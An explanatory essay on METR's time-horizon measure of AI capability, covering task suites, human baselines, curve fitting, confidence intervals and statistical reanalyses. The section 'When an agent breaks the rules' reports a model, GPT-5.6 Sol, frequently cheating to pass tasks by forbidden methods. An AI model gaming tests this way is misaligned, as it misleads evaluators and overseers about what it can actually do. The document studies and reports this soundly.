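# Measuring AI capability by the length of human work, and why researchers disagree about what current systems can do

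## What a claim about AI capability has to specify

People who build, test and forecast artificial intelligence often describe its abilities in units of human work, such as a task that takes a person sixteen hours, a share of the tasks in an occupation, or a year of work. These units are easier to understand than test scores, the older way of reporting progress, which mean little to anyone who has not seen the test.

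Claims about AI capability can be hard to pin down even when they use familiar units such as hours or years of human work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam discusses influential forecasts that AI systems will be able within a year to complete, on their own, tasks that would take people years. He argues that records of real work inside AI companies contradict these forecasts. Whether he is right depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "a task that would take years" means, and people on both sides of such disputes use the phrase for quite different things.

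### Models, agents and benchmarks

A *model* is a trained program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. On its own, it answers once and stops. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, perhaps hundreds of times. This software is called the *harness*, or scaffold. It gives the model its tools (such as a web browser or a terminal for running programs), stores notes for it, and may allow it repeated attempts. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold, and the two together succeed or fail at a task.

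A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until the best systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. This is called *saturation*. Because the tasks in one benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty, it covers only a short stretch of progress.

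A *human baseline* is a timed attempt at a task by a person with relevant skills, and the time taken is used as the task's length. Among the examples Kwa and colleagues list, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only sample files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours. A task's length stays the same however long an AI system spends on it.

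### The six parts

Someone might claim that "AI can prepare a small firm's annual accounts, which is two days' work." A sceptic would have to ask six questions before trying to prove this false.

A claim about AI capability has to specify which system it covers and which tools that system has. An agent that can open a firm's bank records is a different system from a chat window into which the owner pastes figures. Testers call their effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, describes a claim that omits it as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A model that fails without tools may well succeed with them. Conversely, if an engineer spent a month adapting the software around the model to one firm's books, success there is weak evidence that the system would work for other firms.

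The claim also has to specify the set of tasks. Some small firms keep tidy ledgers and others keep a shoebox of receipts, so the claim needs a rule for choosing firms. This choice can affect the result more than everything else in the claim. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that if researchers had measured AI by chess, the programs of the early 1990s would have seemed able to handle work lasting hours or days.

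The two-day figure also depends on who is timed. Rein rejects timing a random person off the street, who would never do such work in real life. Even suitable people vary widely. He mentions a small data-processing script that might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one 15 or 30. Familiarity matters as well as skill. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. A bookkeeper who has worked with the firm for ten years might finish its accounts in an afternoon, and the same AI performance would then count as half a day's work.

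The claim also needs a success rate, but a percentage alone doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or on some attempts at every task. Suppose system X always gets the accounts right for half the firms and never for the other half, while system Y gets any firm's accounts right on half of its attempts. Both score 50%. If the owner can recognise a correct set of accounts, and Y's attempts are independent, four tries with Y will produce one for about 94% of firms. Four tries with X will still produce one for only half. METR places real agents somewhere between these extremes. The success rate a user needs also depends on the task. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), notes that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

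Y's extra tries cost money, so the claim has to specify a budget. Testers usually set it as a limit on running time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It could also be a sum of money or a number of copies running at once. The budget is easily confused with the human time, which is how long the task takes a person. METR's agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an AI system that can do a sixteen-hour task has not necessarily worked for sixteen hours.

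Finally, a claim has to specify who or what judges success. Software can check that the columns add up, but it probably won't detect that the owner's holiday has been recorded as business travel. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates closed-ended tasks, where the system picks from given options, from open-ended ones, where it has to produce something new. Closed-ended tasks are *verifiable*, meaning that a quick automatic check can determine success. So are some open-ended ones, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests. A person has to judge the rest, and an accountant, the owner and a tax inspector may disagree about the same set of accounts.

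*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a good example of how to make a capability claim specific. It proposes replacing "legal capability transfers to practice" with a claim about requests concerning termination clauses in Ontario: when a frozen application and a registered review procedure are used to answer them, fewer than 3% of the final memos will have a substantive defect. A written rule determines which requests count. This claim specifies the system, the tasks and the error rate. It needs no human baseline because it isn't about the length of human work. It would still need someone to count the defects and a limit on what the application and the reviewers may spend.

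An incomplete claim about AI capability can still be true. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point about announcements of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The public cannot tell whether such an announcement is correct until the people making it specify their definition of AGI, the people they are comparing it with, the tasks, and the rule for certifying success.

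### Four readings of "a year of human work"

A *work-year* is about 2,000 hours of work by one person. Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours to a month, or 2,004 to a year. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, equates two work-years with 4,000 hours in *Beyond The Last Horizon*. A calendar year has 8,760 hours, so confusing it with a work-year gives an error of more than a factor of four.

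Converting a year of work into 2,000 hours doesn't specify what those hours consist of. Suppose a museum has 24,000 uncatalogued photographs, and a cataloguer needs five minutes for each, or 2,000 hours in total. An agent catalogues them all in a weekend, and when the cataloguer checks a large random sample, she finds the entries as good as her own. The museum can truthfully say that AI has done a year of human work.

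A year of work can mean *many short tasks whose human times add up to a year*. An evaluator can confirm a claim of this kind by counting the outputs that pass inspection, multiplying by the human time for each, and subtracting the hours people spent on checking and repair. An agent that is good only at five-minute tasks could meet this standard if somebody pays for enough of them. METR does not count such a collection as a long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and solve them without communicating.

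The director, impressed, asks the agent for a history of the collection, a book that would take a curator a year in the archive. This is *one connected task*. A curator who found a letter in her seventh month showing that the founder bought half the photographs from a forger would go back and rewrite chapter two. The agent finds the same letter but leaves chapter two unchanged, so the finished book contradicts itself. METR describes a long task in a similar way, as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

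Confirming the connected reading would take more than one good book, because a single success does not establish a rate. It would take a set of varied projects, each with good evidence that one competent person needed about 2,000 hours, and a system that completed them at the stated rate and to the standard of the human versions. The system would also have to receive each project whole. This condition matters because the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) that very long projects, even the proof of Fermat's last theorem, almost always break down into subtasks that do not require a view of the whole. If he is right, the catalogue and the book differ less than they seem to. But someone has to divide the project into subtasks, and do it again when the letter turns up. If the curator does this, her hours should be counted.

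*Filling a job for a year* is different again. The museum's registrar, who arranges loans, has to respond when an insurer phones with a question, a crate arrives damaged or a lender changes her mind. Few of these tasks take more than a day, so an agent that could not write the book might still do the job well. Nor would writing an excellent book from an archive that doesn't change show that an agent could handle such events. Kwa raises this ambiguity when he asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the person's whole job independently. He answers that there is "no right answer", because METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human.

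The way to find out whether an AI system can do a job is to give it the job for twelve months, with the access and the manager a person would have, and to log every hour that colleagues spend stepping in when it fails. At the end, the employer decides whether she would have kept a person who did the same work. A test made of separate tasks can raise or lower expectations of the outcome, but it cannot replace the trial, because part of the job is noticing what needs doing.

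A claim could also refer to *a year's worth of research progress*. The museum has a conservation laboratory where five scientists study why old prints fade. Together they work 10,000 hours in an ordinary year, so a year of the laboratory's progress represents five work-years. Suppose an agent writes analysis software that would have taken one of them 2,000 hours, or one work-year. Every experiment still needs strips of paper to sit under lamps for six months, so at the end of the year the laboratory knows about what it would have known anyway. The agent has done a work-year of labor and produced almost no extra progress. A small amount of work could also produce a lot of progress, if ten minutes' reading turned up a published result that spared the laboratory a year of pointless experiments.

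Confirming this reading requires a measure of progress chosen in advance, the laboratory's earlier pace on that measure, and a reason to attribute the difference to the AI rather than to another change, such as extra lamps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of the AI company Anthropic that made this kind of comparison, between the pace of improvement in the company's models and the pace in an earlier period. Staff had also estimated how much faster they personally worked with AI, but METR considered those estimates very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. Kwa explains that converting a time horizon into a speed-up requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves.

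### Where the time unit came from

The word "horizon" entered the discussion with a different meaning. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shared her *Draft report on AI timelines*. To estimate when AI that transforms society might arrive, she needed to know how much computing it would take to train. One input was the "effective horizon length", the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to it has made it better or worse. Cotra measured this in subjective seconds, meaning time as the model would experience it. Feedback comes almost at once in next-word prediction, but the consequences of a decision in running a company may take years to appear.

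So Cotra's horizon is a property of a training problem and helps determine how much compute the training takes. It is not the length of task a finished system can do. The AI Futures Project, which quotes her definition and knows of no earlier discussion, says its own use of the term comes more directly from Ngo.

In 2023, Ngo proposed defining AGI relative to a length of time instead of as a single threshold. A *t-AGI* is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time *t* for the task. A one-second AGI recognises objects and ungrammatical sentences. A one-hour AGI sits exams, writes short articles and diagnoses patients. A one-month AGI founds a startup or writes an operating system, and a one-year AGI beats people at basically everything. Ngo chose experts for the comparison because laypeople have hardly any experience of most tasks. He also defined a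 (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any *n* people who work together for time *t*.

Ngo deliberately did not specify a budget, meaning how many copies of a system run and for how long, because he guessed that a system able to do a task at all could nearly always do it cheaply. A commenter objected that a month spent summarising an enormous book has little in common with a month spent inventing a new kind of laser sensor. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together in time than one would guess without his framework.

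METR's paper of March 2025 turned the idea into a measurement. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea and mention similar concepts in Cotra's work. They replaced Ngo's "most cognitive tasks" with a collection of software and research tasks, and they counted whether an agent completed a task rather than whether it beat the experts. The resulting *time horizon* is the time humans take to complete tasks that a system is statistically predicted to complete at a stated rate, such as 50% (the *50% horizon*) or 80% (the *80% horizon*).

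METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the announcement of the paper, says METR chose time because agents seemed to have trouble stringing many actions together more often than they lacked the skill for any single step. Rein adds that models could already answer questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, yet still struggled with errands, so METR wanted a measure that sets expertise aside and more closely tracks the number of steps a task requires.

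Kwa and colleagues distinguish their forecast of a one-month horizon, which concerns software tasks, from a forecast of one-month AGI in Ngo's sense. They stress that any horizon is relative to a domain, a set of tasks, and the skill and background knowledge of the people who supplied the times. METR has since enlarged its collection of tasks, and in November 2026 it returned to estimating the difficulty of tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

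## How timed task suites produce a time horizon

METR estimates an agent's time horizon by timing people on a collection of tasks, having the agent attempt the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate. It therefore depends on METR's choice of tasks and people as well as on the agent.

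### The tasks

The original suite, which Kwa and colleagues described in March 2025, had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 come from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), and each is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds. In one, the test-taker picks which of four files, including credentials.txt, is most likely to contain a password. METR needed such easy tasks to measure older models, because GPT-3 scored zero on all the longer ones. Staff wrote the SWAA tasks before any model had attempted them, so they could not favour tasks on which models did well or badly.

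Another 97 tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. A one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules, and the data-conversion program described earlier takes about an hour. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of the longest tasks, which is to fix the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip. That takes about 30 hours.

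The remaining seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, and METR rates each at eight hours. In one, the agent receives a language model with a scrambled table of word representations and has to recover as much of the model's performance as it can.

Every task comes with written instructions, any files the agent needs, and a program that scores the result. Automatic scoring lets researchers run thousands of attempts, but it restricts what the suite can contain. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave little room for value judgments and involve no other agents. Few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

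In January 2026 METR replaced this suite with Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks from HCAST, removing 15 and revising 53, for a total of 228. Many of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were too easy to pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

### Timing people

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who average about five years of experience. According to Lee, METR pays them at least $50 an hour. They also earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens to catch cheating. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, for the original suite.

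METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which is far too much for a SWAA task that takes two seconds. METR therefore timed its own staff on these tasks using a web page that stopped the clock when they chose an answer.

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the ordinary average is two and a half hours, but the geometric mean is two, the square root of one times four. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts heavily skew completion times, and because it predicts agents' success better. METR estimates that using the ordinary average would increase task lengths by about 25%.

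METR leaves failed attempts out of this average. That excludes nearly half the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, where only 286 of 558 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise or got bored, and the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early to move on to a task with better expected pay. But suppose two people each finish a task in three hours and a third fails after eight. METR's method would count it as a three-hour task, which is probably too short.

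Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the baseliners and found a human 50% horizon of about one and a half hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low, again because of the payment scheme. Still, it means that a model with an eight-hour horizon is not simply equivalent to a person with eight hours to spend.

Timed task suites usually measure how long people take to finish a task, but RE-Bench gave people eight hours to get the best score they could. METR used the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours as the pass mark.

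METR's researchers estimate the length of tasks that have no successful baseline, which included 21 tasks in the original suite. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks that it rates at eight hours or more. METR (2026) found that about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

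With errors this large, the tasks with the longest estimated times probably rank there partly because someone overestimated them. That inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, so it isn't clear whether the longest tasks take more or less time than METR's figures.

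Familiarity with the work makes an even larger difference. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real problems from one of METR's code repositories and gave them to the staff who maintained the code and to outside contractors. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Across the problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Four comparisons are too few to show that this ratio holds generally, but if it did, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

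### Running the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes any faults unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent on the full suite, with limits on tokens and running time. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR now runs each agent six times per task. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark, usually the target the human baseliners had to reach.

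Software and staff then look for runs where the agent may have passed without doing the task properly, and several people review the suspicious ones. They also check whether the agent ran out of tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Repeating the process can give a different time horizon for the same model. When METR moved to a new testing platform in January 2026, it reran five models on the original tasks. The 50% horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and rose from 122 to 164 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR attributes most such changes to chance, although two of the five models did measurably better on the old platform.

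Before fitting the curve, METR gives related tasks less weight. For example, HCAST has several tasks about building crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can probably do the others. METR calls such a group a task family and weights each task in a family of *n* by 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### From success rates to a horizon

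METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β (log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h₅₀* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β (beta) determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h₅₀*, x is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. For each model, METR's software searches for the values of *h₅₀* and β that make the agent's record of passes and failures most probable.

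Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, it assumes that going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten hours to 20. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) find that this assumption fails for tasks that take people two to 30 minutes.

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so x must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. The ratio of 289 to 27 is 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings. Therefore:

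β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

A β of 0.405 means each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by a third. The odds are even at 289 minutes and two to three at twice that length, a 40% chance of success. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which makes β about 0.58 for the same curve.

A task that takes a person 16 hours, or 960 minutes, is 1.73 doublings above the 50% horizon. That gives x = −0.70 and a predicted success rate of about 33%. So a model with a horizon of under five hours should still complete about a third of 16-hour tasks, which people miss when they treat the horizon as a limit on what a model can do.

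The same formula gives absurd answers at high success rates. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, so x is 4.6. Dividing by β gives 11.3, and halving 289 minutes 11.3 times gives about seven seconds. This would mean that Claude Opus 4.5 is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person seven seconds or less, such as picking a file name.

The 99% horizon comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, because it depends on failures that happen once in a hundred attempts and METR's suite has few tasks of any given length. Kwa, writing for METR, estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99%, and the method would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

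Even the 80% horizon depends partly on results from long tasks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Kwa notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks. METR demonstrated the reverse effect with Claude Opus 4.6. An analyst changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the few failures on easy tasks had been making the whole curve flatter.

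### The interval around the estimate

A different set of tasks would have given a different horizon. METR estimates how different by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples at random from the data it already has. It draws task families, allowing the same family to come up more than once, then draws tasks within those families, and finally draws runs of those tasks. It fits the curve again to each new sample and repeats this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

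For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 1.8 to 21 hours). Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval accounts for the limited number of tasks and runs, but not for errors in the human times or the possibility that the true curve has another shape.

METR has more confidence in the growth rate than in the horizons themselves. If the suite contains tasks that suit AI unusually well, every model's horizon goes up together, and the growth rate hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

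Forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on any single horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At one doubling every 218 days, models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

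### The results from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR has published horizons on two suites and has corrected the fitting method once, so figures for the same model can differ by more than half. Bracketed figures in the table are 95% intervals. The first two columns come from METR, except the 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR's Joel Becker recalled in an interview with Lee. In the last column, the rounded figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and the interval for Opus 4.6 come from Lee, and the central estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from METR. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report by The Decoder.

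| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, after the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | about 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | – |
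| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 14.5 h | 12 h (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | – | – | at least 16 h (8.5–55) |

GPT-5's time horizon is 55% longer in the second column than in the first, although the model is the same. Comparing figures from different columns can therefore show progress that didn't happen. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original suite and 1.5 times on the new one, but comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one gives 2.3.

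The new suite also changed the trend. Estimates for the early models fell and those for several later ones rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024 alone, it dropped from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says this is a natural result of updating the suite without rigid rules for selecting tasks. The shortest doubling times rest on few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven models from 2024 and 2025, and said they had little confidence in that trend alone.

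In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The program had penalized steep curves, using a common statistical technique called *regularization*, and this made every curve flatter than the data warranted. A strong model passes most of the tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty made the model's time horizon too long. It generally made the horizons of weak models too short.

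Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times above date from before the correction and are probably somewhat too short. Without the penalty, the curve in the worked example for Claude Opus 4.5 would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be longer than 27 minutes.

### Why the intervals widen at the top

To find where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate where its success rate falls to 50%. Metavert reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR says that none takes more than 30 hours. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task. The lower limit of five hours is much better supported, because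 the suite contains many tasks shorter than that.

Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. METR also recalculated the estimate without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, which includes a task that Opus 4.5 failed on every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

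The suite had too few tasks of the relevant length even before models reached its longest ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best horizons of 2025 were between one and four hours, and that only 14 tasks in the original data fell in that range.

The intervals for Opus 4.6 and GPT-4 are hours apart, which is very strong evidence that Opus 4.6 can do much longer tasks. There is only weak evidence that its horizon is twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

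METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the new suite "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it described the result as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks" and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR introduced far longer and more open-ended tasks in November.

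### When an agent breaks the rules

An agent sometimes gets a passing score by a method that the task forbids. METR calls this cheating and normally counts the run as a failure. This choice has little effect on the horizon for most models, but it determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

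The 50% horizon depended on how the cheating runs were scored, although the agent's behaviour was the same in each calculation. It was about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, when those runs were counted as failures. It was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

The estimates are far apart because the cheating affected several of the long tasks that determine where the curve falls. Counting those runs as failures makes the curve fall within the suite's range of task lengths. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of these tasks, so the remaining data barely limit how high the estimate can go. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five work-years, though the suite's longest task takes less than a week of working time. Counting the runs as successes adds passes on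 those long tasks, which raises the estimate from 71 hours to more than 270.

None of these methods shows what the agent would have done if it had followed the rules. It might have completed some of the same tasks honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Leaving the runs out is fair only if the agent cheats as often on tasks it could do honestly as on tasks it couldn't, and nobody knows whether it does. Counting the runs as successes measures the ability to get a passing score, which is not much use to someone who wants the work done. The standard method at least has a practical use, because it measures how often the agent did the task as instructed.

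METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### What METR says the number does not mean

METR has repeatedly corrected misreadings of its results, including some about the success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent completes half its attempts at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

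A two-hour horizon also does not mean that people can hand over all their shorter tasks. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. An agent with a longer horizon may need help half as often, but its mistakes are likely to be more complicated and may each take a person longer to fix.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do anyone's job, partly because much of the work in a job has no automatic test of success. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored automatically.

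Finally, the horizon applies to the kinds of task in the suite. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

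## Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

METR's method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's suite, where agents fail more often on longer tasks. But one task may take a person an hour because it needs careful thought, and another because it needs a lot of typing, which an AI system does almost instantly. Several people have reanalysed METR's published data to see how closely human time matches difficulty for AI, and how much of the time-horizon trend remains where the two differ.

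### Estimating difficulty from the agents' results

*Item-response theory* is a set of statistical methods that examiners use to work out how hard a question is from who gets it right. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, explains it with the example of 200 students sitting a 50-question maths exam. A student's percentage depends partly on which questions were on the exam. With item-response theory, examiners instead estimate an ability for every student and a difficulty for every question, choosing the values that together best explain all the right and wrong answers. A question that only the strongest students answer correctly gets a high difficulty.

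Nguyen and Fithian treat 26 AI systems as the students and METR's 228 tasks as the questions. Their model is:

log-odds of success = α − βθ

Here α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is the same for every system. The model also estimates how difficulty depends on human time. METR's formula makes this relationship a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. Nguyen and Fithian replace the line with a *spline*, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, and require that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. They also allow tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty.

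The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, the time a task takes a person barely predicts how hard it is for AI.

The same multiple of human time can reflect a small gain in ability or a large one. METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from three minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. But a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a three-minute one, so a small gain in ability can raise a system's horizon from three minutes to 30. Raising it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain. Similarly, a system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a four-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task.

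A more flexible curve nearly always fits its own data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their model on tasks not used to fit it. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group after fitting the model to the other four. Their model did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. The two versions give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the correction mostly changes estimates of past progress.

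Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled the systems' estimated abilities to fit METR's chart, the abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the suite ends. If difficulty were flat between one week and one month, horizons could jump from one to the other with little improvement in the systems.

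Moss fitted a similar model and examined how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon could mean that a system completes a task of average difficulty for its length 80% of the time, or that it completes 80% of all attempts at tasks of that length. The second standard is stricter because the success rate can fall from 80% to nearly zero on very hard tasks but can only rise to 100% on very easy ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes by the first standard and about five minutes by the second.

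Moss concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold. Kwa replied that METR's figure, 42 minutes for Opus 4.5, is closer to the stricter standard, because METR fits its curve to every attempt, including those on unusually hard tasks. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own model using the stricter standard, and its 80% horizons were about twice METR's. He suspects that Moss's horizons were so short because they include noise from tasks whose length METR's researchers only guessed. Because these estimates differ so much, 80% horizons are much less certain than METR's single figures suggest.

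Moss also found that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit the recent data equally well. The steady model predicts a one-month horizon in September 2028, and one accelerating model predicts it in November 2027. For a 125-year horizon, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. Someone who expects acceleration therefore needs a reason from outside METR's data.

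### Errors in the human times

These models treat the human times as exact, although METR often has only a few timed attempts per task, or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes the uncertainty in human times in its estimates of time horizons and doubling times. AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. This increases the measured length of tasks, and therefore the horizon of any agent that can do them.

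ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another. Horizons changed by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.5's horizon on the newer suite, about 5.3 hours, could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.3 hours.

The doubling time survives such an error because all the horizons move together. Only an error that changes with task length can alter it.

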